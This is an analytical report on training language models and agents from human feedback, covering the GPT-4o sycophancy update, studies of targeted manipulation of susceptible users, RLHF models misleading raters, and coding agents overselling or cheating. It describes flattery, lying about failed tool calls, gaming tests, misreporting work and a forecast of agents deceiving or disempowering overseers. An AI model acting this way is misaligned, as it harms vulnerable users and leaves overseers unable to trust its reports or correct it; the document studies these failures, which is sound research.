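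| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At the baseline rate, users give only about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so even this large test was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is roughly 1% to 19%.

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often use hearts to end a conversation. The policy learned to end conversations itself, sometimes saying goodbye several times in a row. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

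The reward model accurately predicted which responses would get a heart, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also penalised proper refusals, since few users send a heart in response to a refusal. New reactions would have the same bias, so they wouldn't correct these faults.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days later, OpenAI blamed this behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback and called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

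According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't measure how much the ratings alone contributed.

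An extra reward for user approval can be useful, but too much weight on it can train a model to flatter users. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Above about 29%, the flattering answer ranks first and training pushes the policy towards flattery. OpenAI has not published the reward weighting it used.

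OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released it.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

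In the A/B test, users judged the new model's own answers and favoured the update, so collecting this feedback more often would probably not have prevented the mistake. Fresh feedback can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts what people will like, but it can't correct people's tendency to like being agreed with. Paid raters can also misjudge an answer when its polish hides its faults.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block future releases, even if A/B results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let users opt in to a trial phase to give direct feedback. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs ratings. In the first, it said it would put heavy weight on long-term satisfaction.

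### How a policy can target a few users

The problem with the GPT-4o update affected so many conversations that OpenAI noticed it within days. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied a problem that would be harder to notice. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, on ratings from simulated users.

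In each round, another language model played the users, chatting with the current policy and giving the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single outputs marked as good or bad. They repeated this until ratings stopped improving.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the policy encouraged drug use or violence when the user wanted approval for it. When a booking tool failed, the policy claimed to have booked the ticket, because the user couldn't see the error. It also left out the dangers of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political opinions.

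At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward it, those whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent. Even when these users were only 2% of the population, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

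A small share of users is enough because the policy can adapt to each user. Suppose a harmful answer raises approval by 0.8 among the 2% and lowers it by 0.8 among the rest. Giving that answer to everyone would reduce average approval by about 0.77, but giving it only to the 2% would raise the average by 0.016. A developer looking only at the average would see a slight improvement.

The usual precautions were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, didn't reduce the harm much, though it improved scores on safety benchmarks. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of the trip. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard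 tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers used simulated users and instructed them to reward bad answers, so the results are little evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But the mechanism requires only that some users reward harmful answers and that the policy can recognise those users. It can do so from a user's messages and perhaps a stored history, whereas it normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

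### Learning from what users write

Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a follow-up message, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, distinguishes corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections, which identified the fault precisely.

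Such material is plentiful. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with a second source to study 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites research in which users pushed back against AI assistants' outputs 44% of the time, far more often than Meta's users sent hearts.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn these messages into rewards without a separate reward model. They run the same model twice over an answer it has already given. The first time, it sees only the conversation before the answer. The second time, it also sees the user's next message. Each token then gets the score

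$$\log \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is the token's probability in the first run and $p_2$ is its probability in the second, in both cases given the part of the answer before it.

In one of their examples, the user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. If the first word of the explanation had a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.1 after it, its score is $\log(0.1/0.6) \approx -1.8$. The word "yes" keeps roughly the same probability, so its score is close to zero. Training therefore discourages the explanation but not the correct answer.

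The training data was 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. About 6,000 other conversations were unusable because the user never replied to the first answer. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

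Other studies differ on how much these messages help. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 examples of feedback from WildChat and used them to build a reward model that matched or beat conventional ones. The model improved when the data came from more users. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones.

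Most of this work uses a fixed set of feedback. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so users were not reacting to the model being trained. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from a fixed set of conversations, and predicts major further gains if a deployed model learned continually from its own users. That prediction is unconfirmed, and the nearest public evidence is Cursor's modest results with Composer.

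Simulated users could provide reactions without exposing real people to a model in training. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes simulators that reply to each answer and also produce a private reaction and a rating. These simulators matched real users' ratings better than ordinary prompted simulators did. But a simulator's training data only covers people up to the time it was collected, so the simulator can't show how users will respond to a new kind of fault.

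### Training agents on real work

Jackson and colleagues expect user reactions to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks. They say that Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work for hours before returning a complete result for the user to judge.

Ryan Greenblatt expects AI companies to train on such real tasks. He reports that current agents often oversell their work, and training on real tasks could make them try harder and cheat less in obvious ways, which gives companies a commercial reason to do it. He discusses the consequences in an appendix, written mostly by Alex Mallen, to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026).

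The same training could also teach an agent to care about outcomes in the real world. In a simulated environment, the reward depends on a test that ends with the task. In long-term real use, it may depend on whether anyone ever discovers a hidden fault, or even on whether the agent has altered the code that computes its reward. An agent that learned to pursue this kind of reward would have reasons to deceive or disempower its overseers. Greenblatt and Mallen think that sufficiently capable agents of this kind might try to take control from humans.

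This argument is a forecast, and no experiment has tested all of it. Composer's broken tool calls support one part, since the policy learned to exploit the way Cursor processed real data. They don't show that Composer acquired any goal beyond the immediate reward.

How long a developer waits before assigning the reward can determine whether an agent does better by hiding a fault or admitting it. Suppose the agent receives 1 if it hides a fault and the user accepts the work, −1 if the user finds the fault in time, and 0.4 if it admits the fault. Hiding it yields $1 - 2q$ on average, where $q$ is the chance of discovery, so the agent does better by hiding the fault whenever $q$ is below 30%. Waiting a week instead of an hour gives the user more time to find the fault, which lowers the average reward for hiding it. But it also rewards the agent for what happens over a week, which is the kind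 of long-term incentive that worries Greenblatt and Mallen. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction involves a similar trade-off.

They also expect inoculation prompting to work less well. This safeguard adds an instruction during training that permits a certain kind of cheating, so that the habit is less likely to carry over to situations without the instruction. Customers' tasks run without the instruction. A developer can insert it afterwards, but the rollout is then off-policy, because the policy generated its actions without it. Generating a new rollout with the instruction would mean repeating the task, which may be impossible if the agent has already sent an email or deleted files.

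Irreversible actions also make ordinary learning harder. In a simulated environment, a developer can run several attempts at the same task and compare their rewards. A real user normally sees one attempt, so a low reward could reflect a bad answer, a difficult task or a demanding user. This may be one reason Cursor needs large batches to see progress. A model trained with a policy gradient also learns by trying different actions, some of them bad. A bad Tab suggestion wastes a moment of the user's time, but a bad action by an agent with access to a company's database could do lasting damage.

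Learning from users' reactions also raises privacy problems that paid rating mostly avoids, because a laboratory can choose what its raters see. Users' sessions may contain unpublished code, medical details or messages from people who never agreed to this use. The developers whose sessions make up SWE-chat opted in, and a commercial service would need similar permission. Permission is harder to withdraw than to give, because deleting a stored session wouldn't remove what the model had learned from it. If the model is updated every two hours, a user who withdraws after a month does so 360 updates later. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* leaves privacy-preserving personalisation to future work.

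A more cautious developer could use real sessions to find faults without training on them directly. If users keep complaining that an agent claims to have run tests that it never ran, the developer can build an environment that reproduces the situation, run the current policy in it many times, and pay raters to check the agent's reports. This gives up some realism and most of the savings from using unpaid feedback, but any mistakes the agent makes in the environment can be undone.

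## What raters reward when they cannot check the work

Paying raters to check an agent's reports works only if they can tell a true report from a false one. If they all believe the same false report, collecting more judgements or collecting them sooner doesn't help.

### Errors that more raters can't correct

Suppose nine raters judge whether a report is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

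$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90$$

Now suppose the report is wrong but so polished that all nine raters believe it. The majority is then wrong too, and would still be wrong with ninety raters. Agreement rates between raters can't reveal this problem, because the raters all agree.

Both kinds of error can occur in the same set of reports. If every rater misjudges the same 20% of reports, and raters are independently right about 87.5% of the others, each rater is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority vote of nine raters is right only about 80% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 80%.

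Real raters seem to make many of the same mistakes as one another. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people recruited online check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. A simple model in which about 19% of the sentences mislead every rater would produce both the 75.1% and the 80.6%, though some of the reference labels could also be wrong.

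Raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out in training, but a policy can learn to cause a mistake that many raters share. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct reports, 30% of visibly wrong reports and 70% of wrong reports that look finished. Making a visibly wrong report look finished raises the average reward by 0.4, and then correcting the work adds only 0.2. If polish is also easier to learn than correctness, the policy will probably learn polish first.

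### The robot hand

OpenAI and DeepMind ran into this problem even though their feedback was on-policy. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects, using the same kind of clip comparisons as the Atari policies. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

Raters who saw the same camera view would have kept rewarding the trick, even if their judgements had been fresh or there had been more of them. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

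Fresh feedback corrects only the faults that raters can see, such as padding. So as on-policy training continues, more of the remaining faults are ones that raters miss or, like GPT-4o's flattery, ones that people like.

### Language models that mislead their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether language models learn similar tricks. For each of two tasks with known correct results, people judged a model's answers to 250 questions before and after reinforcement learning.

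In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 16 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute, so raters could only skim or search.

In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

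The false-approval rate in the last column is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Reward during training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
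| Reading | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. The raters didn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

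The trained model's arguments contained fewer contradictions, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their outputs were actually correct, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

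These results come from Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The study also didn't use on-policy human feedback, since no person judged any output while the policy was learning. The programming reward imitated raters, who had usually written two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

### A challenge to the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the reading experiment's code. The code cut the stories to about 482 tokens, so in 86% to 88% of examples the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. It also left the story out of the reward model's input entirely. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing.

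The critics reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased while accuracy fell.

They blame the missing text for the original result, but their follow-up test makes the cause less clear. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference. They didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

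Wen and colleagues' raters were misled, so the dispute is about how often ordinary training would produce a model that misleads raters. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was a realistic part of the design. That defence is weak for chat answers about a short text, because a developer can easily give the reward model the text. It is stronger for agent tasks, where a rater who reads an agent's summary but not its log is in much the same position as a reward model scoring an argument about a story it wasn't given.

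*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF made answers both more popular and more misleading. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In the paper's Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

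### Why agent work is harder to check

A 100,000-token agent log is about 75,000 words, which takes more than five hours to read. The hypothetical agent run described earlier allowed an hour per judgement, enough to read about a fifth of it. Reading every log in full at $111 an hour would raise total wages from $227 million to about $1.2 billion.

Voting works badly when raters read only part of a log. Suppose the agent deletes a failing test at one point, and nine raters each read a different random fifth. There is about an 85% chance that at least one of them sees the deletion, but less than a 2% chance that five or more do. The majority will almost always approve the work, even when a rater has proof that it is faulty. Asking raters to list the faults they find, and checking each one, would preserve that information.

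Hurried raters would probably all start with the agent's final report. If the agent falsely claims there that it ran the full test suite, no single line in the log will reveal this. A rater has to search the entire log to find that the run is missing. Casper and colleagues point out that limited time or attention can have the same effect as hiding information from the rater. They also note that, for a given budget, including long conversations lowers the quality of feedback.

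### What the remedies cost

The table uses the same figures as the hypothetical agent run.

| Remedy | Added cost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| More time | $111 for each extra hour | The same extra hour before the reward arrives |
| Specialist raters | Higher wages, or paid practice for existing raters | Often weeks to recruit them, then little if enough are available |
| Tools that run the work | Computing, plus expert time to write good tests | Minutes if the tests exist |
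| AI critics | About 33 cents to read a log once, plus the rater's time to check the criticisms | Minutes, plus the checking |
| Waiting for consequences | Little extra reading, but someone has to record the outcomes | Days to months |

### More time, better raters and better tools

Extra time helps when the rater knows what to look for. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in the reading task, so careful readers could evidently find them. But Casper and colleagues cite a study of summaries in which raters with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors.

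OpenAI found similar limits when paid reviewers checked code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT, who had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per example, but they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than AI models did. The paper attributes this mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular library, and the difficulty of the bugs. Hiring people who know the right library would address only the knowledge gaps.

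Giving raters practice may improve accuracy with less rater time per item than adding more raters. By the final wave of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the rating pool had more experience of fact-checking, and individuals working without AI were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote in the first wave. Raters produced about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave and 13 in the last, so the 5.5 ratings in a first-wave vote took about 13 minutes, while a single rating in the last wave took under five. This comparison is approximate because the last wave's average speed includes raters with AI assistance. Working more slowly may also explain part of the improvement.

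Developers can use tools to check some claims that raters would otherwise have to take on trust, for example by rerunning the tests when an agent reports that they all pass. But the raters in Wen and colleagues' study could also run the programs, and they still approved nearly half of the wrong ones after the policy was trained. They ran only a few simple tests, which missed errors that the benchmark's own tests, an average of 34 per problem, caught. Running a program reveals only the errors that the chosen tests cover, and a policy trained repeatedly on the same simple tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

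### AI critics that point out errors

To train an AI critic called CriticGPT with RLHF, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to rate critiques of that code. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that contractors wrote by editing the model's output were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own, but were no more comprehensive than the model's.

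CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases. CriticGPT chose which answers to flag, so the comparison doesn't show that critiques made raters four times as perceptive. But it does suggest that flagging lets raters find serious faults by reviewing fewer answers, about four per fault instead of about seventeen without critiques.

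McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training a policy on the assisted judgements improved it. They warn that a critic could give raters a new consistent bias, replacing independent human errors with a shared one. They also say that their setting doesn't represent future agents, because the code examples were short and included no multi-file projects.

### When assistance misleads the rater

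In the DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues measured the errors that assistance can introduce. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, well above the human majority's accuracy. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the valid runs agreed.

On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human ratings for those sentences and AI ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and people had to rate only 15% of the sentences.

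The researchers also gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and compared their accuracy on the same 280 sentences. Showing search results and quoted evidence worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

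Also showing raters the reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. The overall improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For example, a loss of about 22 points on the 40% of sentences the AI got wrong would cancel a gain of 15 points on the 60% it got right.

Another group of raters saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. The debate neither misled nor helped them, possibly because they ignored the long text.

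Using majority ratings from people who had seen the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In the final wave, evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, reduced the odds of a correct rating by about 27%. Someone who is normally right 75% of the time would then be right about 69% of the time.

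Dividing the work by confidence also leaves errors that training could exploit. Based on the published percentages, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it rated confidently. These mistakes make up about three quarters of the errors left in the best combined system, because no person's rating counted for those sentences. A policy trained against this system could earn rewards by producing false statements that the AI confidently accepts. Sending people a random sample of the confident cases would give the developer a chance to notice this.

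### Judging after the consequences are known

A rater may not need to find a hidden fault if the fault has time to cause visible problems. A month after an agent changes a program, the developer may know whether the change caused failures or whether another engineer had to replace it. The rater can then use that information, which wasn't available when the agent finished, to judge the work.

The wait is too long for live training. With one update per hour and a one-week delay, the policy changes 168 times before the reward arrives, well beyond the lag of 64 updates at which the correction method in *COPC* still worked. A developer could instead use delayed judgements periodically, to train a reward model that recognises signs of later failure. Those judgements would be more accurate than immediate ones but would describe an older policy.

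Outcomes can also mislead, because a sound change may fail through somebody else's mistake and a faulty one may survive because nobody uses it. If 10% of faulty changes cause visible trouble within a month, rewarding every change that survives that month would reward 90% of the faulty ones. Waiting a year would reveal more faults, but the laboratory would probably have replaced the policy by then.

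For some tasks, a developer can let raters see the consequences of the work before they judge it. After an agent finishes a data pipeline, for example, an engineer could spend an hour running it on new data or adding a feature. This would double both the cost and the duration of each judgement in the hypothetical run, but it would test the work itself rather than the agent's account of it.

Developers can also use a small number of delayed checks to estimate how often raters are deceived. Suppose a developer follows up 200 randomly chosen rollouts that raters approved and finds serious faults in 30. The estimated share of seriously faulty work among approved rollouts is then 15%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If that share rises in later rounds while raters' approval stays the same or improves, the policy may be getting better at satisfying raters without getting better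 at the work.

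## Whether missing human feedback explains the faults of current agents

Some users already find that agents' reports look better than the work behind them. In an April 2026 Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 skipped parts of the long, difficult tasks he gave them and reported that they had finished. He said they mentioned failures in passing or not at all, and stopped early with excuses such as time limits that didn't exist. They also often cheated on very hard tasks.

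In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

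Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks unfinished but cheated more, perhaps because Greenblatt had started giving it harder tasks. On some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. Other agents seldom exposed the cheating. When he asked an agent to merge several solutions and describe their differences, it didn't mention that one solution cheated, though it said so immediately when he asked about it.

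Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He saw it mostly on tasks that are hard to check, and he expects it to be much less common when a programmer closely supervises an agent on ordinary software. His account is one expert's experience with two models, plus what others told him, and he says he often can't tell a misleading report from an honest mistake. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is less competent at loosely specified tasks.

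### Whether newer models have improved

Greenblatt's post prompted a larger study, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). Researchers had a language model read about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and some from their own work. A session counted as overselling if the agent's messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture even though the agent had the information to give an accurate one.

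The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions but 5.7% of Transluce's own. It rated 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively, as severe. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each question and saved the decisions in a file that other agents would treat as final.

The 34.7% includes many small exaggerations. One agent listed a menu link as "verified working" when it had written the link but couldn't see the page. An agent that corrected itself three messages later still counted. Transluce didn't try to measure laziness, though, because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something.

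| Model | SWE-chat sessions | Share with overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 62.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | 54.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 487 | 39.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 166 | 34.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3,741 | 34.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46 | 17.4% |

The newer models appear to do better, but Transluce warns against comparing the models because people used each one for different tasks. The Opus 4.7 figure is also imprecise because the sample is small. Overselling occurred in eight of 46 sessions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31%.

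Anthropic's own tests also show improvement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. But the card also gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Anthropic labels two as fabrication and two others as skipping a check that would have taken little effort.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported the company's best scores so far on an automated audit of behaviour. But Anthropic also found a "surprising number" of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently when it was unsure.

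Cheating has declined on at least one test. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of programming problems that have no honest solution, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Cheating on a fifth of these problems despite an explicit instruction is still a serious fault.

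None of these tests repeats Greenblatt's tasks with newer models. He argues that a fixed test can miss the problem, because agents misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit keeps moving. He gave about a 70% chance that the faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist where even experts disagree about what good work is.

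### The hypothesis and its premises

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He doesn't claim that human raters would solve the problem, and nobody appears to have published that claim as a full argument. It is an inference from his diagnosis, and it needs four premises:

1. Developers train agents mostly on automatic scores.
2. Those scores reward work that appears successful, whether or not it is.
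3. A person who read the current policy's rollouts would penalise misleading reports.
4. The policy would carry that correction over to tasks that nobody had judged.

Automatic scores probably dominate agent training. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers, and report that laboratories have since added other kinds of tasks. But some human feedback remains. Anthropic states in its system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 that it hires workers through data platforms to help improve its models, partly by choosing between outputs. If those workers mostly compare chat answers, their choices would do little to stop an agent from giving a false report at the end of a long task.

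There is good evidence that automatic scores can overrate work. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, compared test results with manual review on 18 real tasks from open-source software. It found that agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes, because of gaps in test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. Training only on test results would not reward a policy for fixing these problems.

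It is less certain whether such scores also teach agents to mislead, but Greenblatt offers some guesses about how they could. Agents tend to skip the parts of a task where a failure would be obvious, which would make sense if graders penalise visible failures more than missing work. They avoid testing a whole program from end to end, perhaps because failed tests coincided with low rewards in training. They may stop early because long attempts lost points or reached a length limit.

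*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* gives a similar explanation, in which the model infers that the grader will make only a shallow check, sets itself an equally easy one, and stops as soon as it passes. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but saw only modest effects on behaviour. This finding only weakly supports the idea that guesses about graders are the main cause.

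Greenblatt suspects that Opus models oversell more than Codex partly because Anthropic trained them on more tasks that are hard to grade. He thinks this training improved their work on such tasks but also made their behaviour more adversarial. If he is right, adding hurried or superficial human judgements could make the overselling worse.

The third premise is plausible for experts who have the full log, enough time and a list of faults to check, but not for raters who read only the final report. The agents usually admitted their omissions when Greenblatt asked, so a rater who asked the right question would catch many of them. But he often discovered problems only after he had relied on the work, and misleading write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Such write-ups can also mislead human raters. *Is the evidence in 'Language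 Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* disputes that paper's experiment but accepts that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Agents with no user to report to

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a post from July 2026, offers a different explanation. It argues that when an agent gets stuck, training rarely rewards it for going back to the person who assigned the work and explaining the problem, as a good employee would.

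Many training environments have no user. Suppose a policy makes 64 attempts at a task that it can't complete honestly. It admits failure in 40 attempts, produces broken work in 23, and passes in one by exploiting a flaw in the tests. If only a pass earns a reward, and the baseline is the average of the other attempts, $\Psi$ is +1 for the cheating attempt and −1/63, or about −0.016, for each honest admission, so training makes cheating more likely and admitting failure slightly less likely.

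A developer could give a justified admission a reward of 0.3. Each admission would then get about +0.10 and each piece of broken work −0.21. But the cheating attempt would still get +0.81, so the developer would also have to fix the tests.

Adding a few impossible tasks to training doesn't necessarily teach an agent to admit failure on long tasks. An environment might reward the agent for reporting that a file doesn't exist, which takes seconds to discover. If no environment rewards admitting failure after ten million tokens of work, the policy can learn to report failure only on short tasks. Even a policy that would have generalized to long tasks would stop admitting failure on them, because it would get no reward for doing so.

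The most original part of the argument is that environments built by different companies may reward different responses to the same situation, for example when an agent might need to refuse a request, ask for clarification, or explain that it has changed the plan. The policy can't learn one rule that satisfies all the environments, so it falls back on the behaviour they all reward, which is to keep working on the task. The author compares this with early RLHF, where raters' conflicting tastes may have taught models to give vague answers that nobody strongly disliked.

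The author calls the explanation speculative and reports "no direct evidence" that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent. The explanation would account for why some people constantly catch agents cheating and others never do, since their tasks may resemble different training environments. Transluce's figures of 34.7% and 5.7% are consistent with this, but the two groups also differed in their projects and working habits.

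The argument doesn't fit all of Greenblatt's observations. It predicts agents that never give up, whereas the agents he observed often stopped too soon. It can explain why they didn't admit to stopping, but they must have stopped for another reason, such as a penalty for long attempts.

Expert raters could stand in for the missing user by rewarding the current policy for clearly admitting failure in its reports. But they would have to agree on when an agent should give up, or their judgements would be as inconsistent as the environments.

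### Rival explanations

The most widely accepted explanation for cheating is that policies learn to exploit faulty environments, such as those whose tests reject correct solutions. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* quotes Sara Price of Anthropic as saying that stronger environments have been the company's main defence against cheating. If the share of exploitable environments is falling, something else must help to explain why the cheating continues.

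Training may reinforce bad habits even when the rollout is honest. The post describes an experiment in which researchers collected a model's solutions to programming problems after telling it that it could write code just to satisfy incorrect tests. They removed every solution that did so, trained a model on the rest without that instruction, and found that it still cheated far more often than before. Apparently, the honest solutions came with reasoning that leaned towards cheating, and the model learned from that reasoning.

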